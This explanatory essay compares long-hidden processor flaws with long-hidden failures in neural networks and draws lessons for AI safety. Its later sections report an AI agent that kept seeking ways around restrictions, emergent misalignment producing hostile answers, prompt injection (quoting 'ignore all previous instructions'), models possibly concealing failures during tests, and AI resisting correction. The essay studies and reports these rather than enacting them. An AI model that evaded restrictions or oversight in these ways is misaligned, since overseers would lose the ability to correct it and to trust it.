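Meta's rate is nearly three times Alibaba's, and Google's is in the same broad range. The rates can't be compared more closely because the studies used different tests on different chips, and Google counted cores per machine. A machine may have several processors with dozens of cores each.

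Alibaba's study is the most informative because it gives exact rates and the chips' manufacturer confirmed every fault. Wang and colleagues tested processors in 28 data centres when they arrived from the factory, again at the data centre, once more before they entered service, and then at regular intervals. They found 3.61 faulty processors in every 10,000. The tests before service caught 3.26 of these. The other 0.35 passed all of those tests, and some also passed several of the regular ones.

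Suppose a service runs on 3,000 processors and faults occur independently. Without testing, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one processor is faulty. After pre-deployment checks, there is about a 10% chance that at least one has a fault that later tests would catch. The true risk is higher, because Alibaba's engineers also traced some errors to faults that none of the 633 programs detected.

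The chips came in nine designs, which the researchers did not name. All nine included faulty processors, at rates from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs did not have lower rates. About half of the faulty processors had only one defective core. Of the 27 the researchers studied closely, 19 made calculation errors and 8 failed to keep data consistent between cores. Errors in floating-point numbers usually affected the fractional digits, so the answer was only slightly wrong and a check for implausible results might not detect the error.

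Manufacturers test too briefly to catch such faults reliably. According to Meta (2022), a processor typically gets a few hours of tests from its maker and at best a couple of days from the company that assembles the server. Meta runs short tests while a machine is doing its normal work and longer ones when it is out of service. Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* reports that the short tests find 70% of the corruptions within 15 days. The rest need the longer tests, which each machine gets about every six months, so a fault may affect results for months before Meta finds it.

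Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Silent Data Errors Are So Hard To Find* attributes these errors to random manufacturing defects, not design bugs. That explanation is probably too simple, because Wang and colleagues found processors in which the same component was faulty in every core, although the cores do not share it. They suspected a weakness in the design as well as in manufacturing. Some faults also appeared only when the processor was hot. Alibaba's researchers therefore built a system that runs the most productive tests first and keeps vulnerable processors cool.

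*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites recent reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba that ordinary processors and AI accelerators still miscalculate in production use.

### How long each kind of fault stayed hidden

The table measures time from the first sale of an affected chip to the discovery or public explanation of the fault.

| Fault | Kind | Found by | Time hidden | Remedy |
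|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenom address translations | One design | AMD | Weeks | Workaround, then a corrected chip |
| Pentium division | One design | Intel, then Nicely | 14 months (Intel), 19 months (Nicely) | Recall |
| Haswell transactional memory | One design | Outside developer, reportedly | 14 months | Feature turned off |
| F00F freeze | One design | Outside Intel | About 4 years | Operating-system updates |
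| Raptor Lake | Ageing | Users, then Intel | 21 to 23 months | Microcode, replacement |
| Atom C2000 clock | Ageing | Intel, after failures in use | More than 3 years | Changed circuit boards, corrected chip |
| Rowhammer | Latent failure class | Kim and colleagues | About 4 years | Partial protection in memory chips |
| Sinkclose | Latent failure class | Nissim and Okupski | About 18 years | Firmware |

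Faults in a single design tend to be found early because they break the specification. Nicely could compare his Pentium with an older computer and see that one was wrong. F00F took longer to find because programs have no reason to contain the invalid instruction that triggers it. Zenbleed, which also put wrong values in registers, went undetected on AMD's Zen 2 for four years until Ormandy built a test that exposed it.

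Even thorough testing of new chips cannot reveal an ageing fault, because the fault appears only after the chips have aged. Customers eventually notice it when their machines fail. With Raptor Lake, most of the delay came in finding the cause after the crashes had begun.

Sinkclose and Spectre did nothing that an ordinary user would notice, so they stayed hidden until someone thought of the attack. For Spectre, that took about 22 years from the first likely vulnerable design to Horn's report. Rowhammer was found sooner, partly because it was a newer problem. Its cause grew worse with each generation of smaller memory cells, while the design practices behind Spectre were already in place in 1995.

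Eight cases are too few to establish a typical time to discovery for each kind of fault. They were also chosen because they are famous, and a flaw is more likely to become famous if it stayed hidden for a long time. Reporters cover an 18-year-old security hole, but when an engineer finds an 18-year-old erratum in a debugging feature, it is just added to a list. Those lists leave out faults that makers did not find or chose not to admit. Intel at first thought that the division error did not qualify as an erratum. Large fleet tests avoid some of this selection bias by checking machines that nobody has complained about, but they still find only the faults their programs can trigger.

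Recent chips may also be worse than they look, because flaws that take 20 years to discover cannot have been found in them yet. AMD's first Zen processors went on sale in 2017, so any known fault in them was hidden for less than ten years. A fault in them that stays hidden as long as Sinkclose did would come to light in 2035.

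## Experiments on neural networks: failures that earlier models already had

Researchers have also found failures in neural networks that had gone unnoticed through several generations of models. This section includes a failure if its discovery date is known and older models either show it when tested or share its cause. A test is stronger evidence than a shared cause alone. The discoverers of Meltdown relied on the weaker kind of evidence when they judged Intel's 1995 processors vulnerable from their design.

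A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient gives that direction. Nobody specifies the right output for every input, so developers judge the trained network mainly by its accuracy on test examples kept out of training.

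A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Most current models are transformers. Their central step, attention, updates each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights are always positive and add up to 1.

### Adversarial examples

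An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image *x* that a network *f* classified correctly, chose a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* that would produce it:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1

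"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so the paper used an approximate search guided by the gradient. The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network. It made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, label a varied set of pictures as ostriches. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image.

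A small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, misread only 1.54% of new digits, but changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about 15 times as strong made the digits barely readable to people, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly.

The same altered images often fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. They then altered images to fool the first network and strengthened the changes to an average of 0.1. The second network misread 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same strength.

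Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that ordinary test images almost never hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation: the networks behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a classifier adds up 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.06 in the worst direction moves the total by 784 × 0.06 × 0.1 ≈ 4.7. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by √784 × 0.06 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17. Testing with random noise therefore gives little warning of the attack.

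The 2013 results support this explanation. Three of the digit classifiers were plain sums of this kind, with no intermediate layers, and they failed too. Keeping one classifier's weights very small more than doubled the change an attacker needed, from 0.062 to 0.14, but that classifier misread 20% of ordinary digits.

Linear classifiers, which rely on plain sums and are often used in spam filters, are much older than AlexNet, and security researchers already knew how to fool them. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, cites earlier attacks on these classifiers and extends them to neural networks and support vector machines, another common type of classifier. The method alters a sample by following the gradient towards a "legitimate" verdict, with an optional term that keeps the sample similar to real legitimate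 ones. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), it made a support vector machine read an obvious 3 as a 7. The attacks on neural networks were very successful with the optional term but had little success without it.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning, dates the field's rise to about ten years earlier. The failure was therefore new mainly to researchers working on image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues had no results yet for convolutional networks on digits, although researchers had used such networks to read handwriting since the 1980s.

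The usual repair, adversarial training, adds altered images to the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it also reduced one network's errors on unaltered digits. However, it only partly protects networks from attack. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of 74% under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Without an attacker, the best networks score nearly 100% on the same set.

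### Small shifts of an image

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so many researchers assumed that moving an object slightly would not affect the result. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed that a small shift or change in size could drastically alter a network's prediction. The oldest design they tested was VGG16, from 2014.

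The fault comes from shrinking the image between layers. Under the sampling theorem, a classical result about signals, fine detail must be blurred away before samples are dropped. Otherwise it reappears as a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing. Many networks shrink the image with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. Max-pooling a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel to become 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which has twice the total. Averaging each pair instead gives 0, 1, 0, 1 before the shift and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 after it, so the output still changes but its total does not.

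*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) notes that networks in 1990 used averaging. Later designers replaced it with max-pooling, which improved accuracy but lost some of the protection. The fault is still older than max-pooling, because Yann LeCun's 1989 digit reader moved its filters two pixels at a time without blurring. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time. These networks share the cause, but the 2018 study did not test them.

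Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted copies of images taught networks to ignore shifts only in images very similar to typical training images. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set would make such a network look more reliable than it is.

Zhang restored the missing blur and found that it made predictions steadier. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a method that chooses which pixels to keep by their values instead of by fixed position, so the chosen pixels move with the image. The prediction then stays exactly the same if pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other, which does not happen in real photographs. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) reports that none of the earlier repairs removed aliasing completely, because other steps in the network also create fine detail. The design it proposes also withstands shifts by fractions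 of a pixel. These repairs are optional, so a network built in the ordinary way still has the fault.

### Stray patches and attention sinks

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patches in plain background areas had extremely large values, which appeared as spots in maps of what the network had detected. The network was using these patches to store the results of its calculations, and lost some of the information about what the patches showed.

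Darcet and colleagues found the spots in networks trained with labels, such as DeiT III from 2022, and in networks trained without labels. The original DINO, from 2021, had clean maps. In its successor, DINOv2, the spots appeared only in the larger versions. The transformer design alone therefore does not always produce the fault.

Their repair adds a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input, giving the network somewhere else to do this work. They report that it removed the spots entirely, but it requires retraining the network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to repair already trained networks by finding the few neurons that create the large values and changing their output while the network runs.

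The fault is hard to measure across designs. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines stray patches as the top 2% by size in each network. Every network has a top 2%, so counting these patches cannot show whether a particular network is affected. The study also compares how closely those patches and the others resemble one another, which is better evidence.

Language models have a similar fault. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao and colleagues (2023) wanted chatbots to handle very long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. With Meta's Llama 2 13B, perplexity on long text rose above 5,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model rates as equally likely to come next, so lower is better. Also keeping the first four tokens reduced perplexity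 to 5.4. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.6, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

Xiao and colleagues traced this to the rule that attention weights must add up to 1. If three earlier tokens contain nothing useful for the current one and each gets a score of −5, each still receives a weight of one third, because the softmax formula raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. A trained model avoids this by giving a high score to the first token, which every later token can attend to, so that the unwanted attention goes there. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks.

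To test a repair, the researchers trained two models with 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers) identically, except that one had a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample. That model needed only the sink token to remain stable on long text, while the other needed several of its first tokens. The experiment isolates the cause well, though it covers only two small models.

The effect was already visible in 2019, when Kevin Clark and colleagues reported that many attention heads in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, put most of their attention on the token that separates sentences, apparently when the heads' usual function did not apply. They did not discover that a model could fail when such a token was missing.

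Developers have since built the fix into new models. *gpt oss*, OpenAI's paper on the open models it released in 2025, describes an extra learned term in the softmax denominator. If that term is 1, the three tokens in the example above together get about 2% of the attention instead of all of it.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A. Two of them had come across the problem while working on another paper.

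Researchers invented celebrities so that the models could not already know the facts being tested. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, which the researchers then paired at random. One group of facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another the description. After training on these facts, the models were no more likely to give the correct name or description in reverse than a random one. GPT-3, from 2020, completed 97% of the description-first facts in the order it had learned and almost none in reverse.

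Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because the web contains many more pages about celebrities than about their parents.

Language models are usually trained to predict the next token, so a sentence that begins with a name doesn't train them to produce the name from what follows. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared models trained in different ways. GLM, which learns by filling in blanks and can use the text on both sides, got about 80% of the answers right on one reversed task. Llama, which only predicts the next token, got none right. A training method that let Llama use both sides raised its score by about 70 percentage points. That improvement within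 one model is the best evidence for the explanation, because GLM and Llama also differ in other ways.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts occur rarely and many appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so that "Uriah Hawthorne composed it" also appeared as "it composed Uriah Hawthorne". This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. The models also did better on standard tests than normally trained models given the same amount of original data.

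The failure persisted in 2025. Shen Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, a language model that learns by restoring hidden words anywhere in a text, and reported that it beat the much larger GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given one in a poem.

### Tokens that training missed

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the embeddings of GPT-2 and the related model GPT-J by similarity. They kept finding strange tokens near the centres of the groups, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat these two tokens, it gave "distribute" for the first and "182" for the second.

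They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that had caused trouble. Of these, 374 also caused trouble in ChatGPT. About 241 were fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty", and 133 produced evasions, insults or unrelated words. By 14 February OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but GPT-3 still mishandled the tokens.

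The tokenizer and the model had learned from different text. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by joining character sequences that often occur together. Commenters on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the tokens to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one number at a time. The members' usernames appeared so often that the tokenizer gave them their own entries, and developers then presumably filtered the forum out of the text used to train the model. According to the follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), all GPT-2 and GPT-3 models share this vocabulary, so it had been in use since 2019.

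Newer models still have glitch tokens, although one later reviewer on the same page believed they were mostly or entirely free of the problem. The reviewer may be right about those particular tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues collected 7,895 glitch tokens from seven language models and three commercial ones (*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, 2024). Land and Bartolo found them in every model they tested, typically making up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary (*Fishing for Magikarp*, 2024).

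Land and Bartolo looked in the embeddings for signs that a token had received little or no training. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a token never occurs in the training data, its input embedding only shrinks. At 0.001% per step, for example, less than 1% of its original size is left after 500,000 steps. The researchers ranked tokens by such signs and asked the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1% as the answer. On OLMo, a model with public training data, this method found 175 of the 191 under-trained tokens that a test of the whole vocabulary found.

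| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Origin of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | Its own |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | GPT-2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | Same data as the model |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | GPT-NeoX |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | GPT-4's, extended |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | GPT-4's, extended |

The most informative comparison is between GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which use the same vocabulary. Only GPT-NeoX was trained on the data used to build it, and OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed bad tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary also worked less well when reused. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" met the researchers' strict criterion for a bad token in GPT-J, which reused that vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself.

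A new vocabulary removes the old bad tokens but can introduce others. Land and Bartolo confirmed bad tokens in Claude 2.1 that had no effect on Claude 3, which appears to use a different tokenizer. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens from their shared vocabulary. GPT-4o's new vocabulary contained phrases from Chinese gambling advertisements that caused the same trouble. OpenAI extended that vocabulary for its open models of 2025.

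In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the whole vocabulary of ten models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7. A token failed if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and between 11.86% and 19.50% of tokens failed. These figures do not mean the problem has grown more than tenfold since 2024, because language models are generally bad at counting characters, and 15 to 29% of the failures involved only counting. The two Llama 3.1 models share one vocabulary, yet the smaller had 22,026 failures and the larger 15,878, so some of the difference must come from the models' abilities rather than from a defective vocabulary.

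Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-5 report is convincing because the model failed to repeat one of the tokens in the vocabulary it shares with GPT-4o. The Opus 5 report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), is unconvincing. It describes strange answers to the unfinished prompt "see the below" and suggests that the model was continuing the prompt as if it were a document, which would explain the answers without a glitch token.

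The simplest repair is to train the tokenizer and the model on similar text. For models that are already trained, Tang and colleagues replace each bad token with a sequence of good ones that spells the same text. "Fortawesome", the name of an icon library, is a single bad token in one model, which responded to it by describing a game about building forts. Deleting such tokens from the tokenizer did more harm than good, because longer tokens are built from them. Without "rastructure", for instance, the tokenizer could no longer form "Infrastructure". Replacing bad tokens in the input fixed 85% of failures on average and left all other inputs unchanged. Developers have to prepare a new list of replacements for each model.

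### Faults in training software

Many developers use the same training programs, so one mistake can affect models that otherwise have little in common. The Adam optimiser, published in December 2014, became a standard way to adjust weights. It divides each weight's change by the typical size of its recent gradients. In *Fixing Weight Decay Regularization in Adam* (2017), Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed out that common software added weight decay to the gradient before this division, so the division scaled the decay too. If one weight has gradients of around 10 and another of around 0.1, the decay shrinks the second about 100 times as fast as the first, relative to its size.

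Adding weight decay to the gradient did no harm in the simpler optimisers before Adam, and programmers kept doing it with Adam. Loshchilov and Hutter's version, AdamW, applied the decay separately and got better results on image classification. AdamW is now a standard choice for training language models. Networks trained with the old version still worked, which is probably why the mistake lasted three years.

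The second mistake concerned gradient accumulation, which lets a computer with little memory process a large batch of examples in several parts. Popular software calculated the average loss per token in each part and then averaged those averages. Suppose one part has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is (20 + 90) / 100 = 1.1, but the software would give 1.5 because each token in the short part counts nine times as much as one in the long part.

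Unsloth, a company that makes software for training language models, publicised the error in October 2024. Hugging Face, whose library many developers use, corrected it within days. According to Unsloth, a user had reported the discrepancy in 2021, but it remained uncorrected until 2024. The error mainly affected fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, often on texts of very different lengths. Initial training usually fills every part with the same number of tokens, which makes the two averages equal.

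### Two findings from 2025

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

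The older GPT-3.5 Turbo also showed the effect, though less often. Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced it in open models from three families by training them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The smallest model had half a billion parameters. These replications make it unlikely that the effect was peculiar to GPT-4o or to code, but they do not show that GPT-2 or other models of its age would behave the same way.

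In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. The effect largely vanished when the two models had started from different weights, which suggests that the lists contained no message another reader could decode.

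Simon Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced the language-model result in open models. Cloud and colleagues had also reproduced the effect in a small network for reading digits. A student network learned to recognise digits by training on a teacher's outputs on noise, when both had started from the same weights. The outputs used in training did not stand for digits. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, whatever the inputs. The cause is therefore present in networks of a kind that people could have trained in the 1980s, but it had little practical importance until developers began training models on one another's output.

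### How long the failures stayed hidden

How long a failure stayed hidden depends on whether one counts from the oldest affected model researchers have tested or from the oldest design that shares the cause. Years are rounded.

| Failure | Date found | Oldest affected model tested | Years hidden | Oldest design with the cause | Years by that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | AlexNet, 2012 | 1 | Multilayer networks, 1986 | 27 |
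| Image shifts | May 2018 | VGG16, 2014 | 4 | LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 29 |
| Stray patches | September 2023 | DeiT III, 2022 | 1 | Vision transformer, 2020 | 3 |
| Attention sinks | September 2023 | BERT, 2018 | 5 | Transformer, 2017 | 6 |
| Reversal curse | September 2023 | GPT-3, 2020 | 3 | GPT, 2018 | 5 |
| Under-trained tokens | January 2023 | GPT-2, 2019 | 4 | GPT-2, 2019 | 4 |
| Adam's weight decay | November 2017 | Networks trained with Adam | up to 3 | Adam, 2014 | 3 |
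| Loss averaging | October 2024 | Not established | at least 3 | Not established | at least 3 |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 2 | Unknown | – |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | GPT-4.1 nano, 2025 | under 1 | Multilayer networks, 1986 | 39 |

The longest times in the last column are the least certain, because researchers have trained new networks using old designs but have rarely tested the original models. The figure of 27 years for adversarial examples also excludes earlier attacks on spam filters, and the figure of five years for attention sinks excludes what Clark and colleagues saw in BERT after one year.

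| Failure | Where the cause lies | How researchers found it | Repair | Status in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Architecture and training | Deliberate search | Adversarial training | No complete repair |
| Image shifts | Architecture | Moving test images | Blurring, alias-free designs | Repairs optional |
| Stray patches | Architecture, in larger models | Spots in feature maps | Registers | Repair possible without retraining |
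| Attention sinks | Architecture | Failure on long text | Sink token, changed softmax | Changed softmax in gpt-oss |
| Reversal curse | Training task and data | By accident | Reversed text, two-way training | Still present in GPT-4o |
| Under-trained tokens | Data | Odd embeddings | Matching data, replacement tokens | Still present in GPT-5 |
| Adam's weight decay | Code | Mathematical analysis | AdamW | Repaired in standard software |
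| Loss averaging | Code | Comparing training runs | Dividing by all tokens | Repaired in standard software |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning data | By accident | Changing the data or its context | Reproduced in open models |
| Subliminal learning | Shared starting weights | Controlled experiment | Unrelated teacher and student | Reproduced in open models |

The two faults in code were the easiest to repair because programmers could check each one against a correct formula. A better vocabulary prevents under-trained tokens, but only in models trained after the change. Faults in the architecture or the training task have lasted longer where the feature that causes them is also useful. For example, next-token prediction produces the reversal curse, but it is also how most language models learn nearly everything else.

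Some of these failures can be seen only in capable models, so a late discovery does not always mean that a fault was hidden for long. The reversal curse can be measured only if a model reliably recalls a fact in the original order. Emergent misalignment appears in coherent answers to open questions, which GPT-2 could seldom give. The stray patches were absent from the smaller versions of DINOv2, so earlier researchers who examined networks of that size had nothing to find. But anyone with access to GPT-2 could have tested for under-trained tokens in 2019, because the test only requires a model to repeat a word.

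## Arguments from chips to AI models

Few people have compared Spectre directly with hidden failures in AI models. Most writers who draw lessons for AI from older technology draw them from computer security in general, while OpenAI argues from its own experience of releasing successive models.

### Who has made the comparison

The most explicit parallel is in *The Spectre of AI*, a company blog post from the maker of the Ulaa web browser. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model will read. Ulaa argues that prompt injection will last for the same reason as Spectre: the weakness comes from the way the product works, and nobody will accept the sacrifices needed to remove it. A company blog is weak evidence about either technology, but the parallel is sound on this point. A language model receives its user's instructions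 and a stranger's web page as tokens in one sequence, and it cannot reliably treat the page as mere data. Publicity did not end the problem. The phrase "ignore all previous instructions" could reportedly still override developers' instructions in OpenAI's leading models for about 22 months from September 2022.

*Security Mindset* applies lessons from two decades of software security to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Its author tested one organisation's website every year and kept reporting the same hole in the same web form, because staff blocked only the inputs used in earlier attacks. Some repairs for Spectre v2 failed similarly. The author wants machine-learning teams to include people who can imagine "entirely new classes of failures", a skill that few people applied to processors before 2016.

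People are also poor judges of their own designs. *AI safety mindset* quotes a programmer who, as a student, invented an encryption scheme he believed no intelligence service could break. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks. The Graz researchers were similarly confident in Intel's testing.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning, compares alignment with adversarial examples in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says models look aligned in ordinary use, but people need them to behave well in the worst case. Processors before 2018 had the same gap between ordinary and worst-case behaviour.

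### The hopeful case

Researchers found Spectre and Meltdown before any known criminal use, and the main software fix for Meltdown was ready within seven months of Horn's report. But in the earlier example of a server fleet, replacing the chips took 87 months from the disclosure.

AI developers replace their products much faster than chipmakers do. According to release dates collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, with versions 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 in between, an average of one new general model every 65 days. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also replace it for every user at once, though it cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. But a quick replacement helps only if it removes the fault, and GPT-J has the same bad tokens as GPT-2 because its developers reused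 GPT-2's vocabulary.

OpenAI bases its safety policy, which it calls iterative deployment, on frequent release. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AI will develop. In the first, one sudden leap leads to dangerous systems, and developers can only practise for it by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2. In the second, which OpenAI now holds, progress is continuous and each system gives developers lessons for the next. The company adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

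Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in its document on safety and alignment. He argued that the document subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Anyone applying that rule to processors would have approved every Intel design from 1995 to 2017. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the document strong given its assumptions but disagreed with several of them.

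OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a practical example. Employees had been using a model built to work alone for long periods, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

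This is good evidence that limited use can expose a failure before wide release, though OpenAI was judging its own repair. The company could also see what the model had done. Ordinary logs don't show a Spectre attack, and 22 years of use on a huge number of machines did not reveal the flaw. Iterative deployment is therefore much better at finding failures that someone can observe than failures that look like normal operation.

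*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) prioritizes detection over prevention and argues that humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people that does not share their aims. If that is right, discovering some failures late need not be catastrophic. But the argument depends on detection, the area where the history of processor faults is least encouraging.

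### The worried case

Intel tested its processors heavily and customers relied on them, yet nobody reported the leaks for two decades. Researchers are still breaking the repairs, and they defeated another Spectre v2 defence in September 2026. A pessimist can reasonably expect failures in AI models to stay hidden as long and their repairs to fail as often.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers normally learn from failures they survive, but that an AI system far more capable than its developers might stop them from correcting it, a danger that processors never posed. Methods tested on weaker systems would then have to work on the first dangerous one. If a method failed, developers would not get the chance to fix it, even if the fix needed only a little more work on the new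 model.

Some critics reply that lessons from security do not carry over to AI, because training a model usually involves no opponent looking for holes in the method. They add that neural networks are forgiving, since a model will usually still work if developers double its size or its training data, while a rocket with fuel tanks twice the size would explode. Defenders of the rocket comparison answer that it was about steering a system towards the right goal, which a powerful engine does not ensure. The history of processors gives them some support, because designers made chips faster for two decades without visible trouble while the leak remained.

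The processor record provides no evidence on the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares, because Spectre never prevented anyone from repairing a computer. OpenAI's experience is more relevant. Its earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, while the newer one often kept looking for a way around it, a failure that tests of the earlier models could not have revealed. OpenAI could still pause the new model and change it, which fits the hopeful view, but one recoverable case cannot show that later ones will be recoverable.

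### Where chips and models differ

Unlike a processor, a neural network has no specification, so its developers have no list of correct outputs to test against. This difference matters greatly for faults like the Pentium's wrong quotients, but much less for Spectre, which broke no specification. SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, says on its blog that Meltdown and Spectre showed that the line between the architecture and the circuits beneath it is "in our head". For leaks, chip makers were in much the same position as AI developers, who have to decide what people expect of a product before they can test for it. The lack of a specification might even help, because an AI developer cannot dismiss a harmful answer by saying that the model meets its specification.

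Spectre also needed an outside attacker. Some model failures do too, including prompt injection and adversarial examples, and these can stay hidden until somebody tries the attack. Others, such as the reversal curse, appear in ordinary use. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a model could also conceal its own failure during tests, and this has no parallel in processors.

Processors from several chip makers were vulnerable to Spectre because they all used the same techniques. Language models have even more in common, since most are transformers trained on overlapping text from the web. A fault in one model is therefore likely to affect others, although once it is discovered, every developer knows where to look.

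Shared weaknesses can undermine layers of defence as well. OpenAI stacks several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or for the same reasons. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, one action in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness they all share, about one in 20 gets through, which is 50 times as many.

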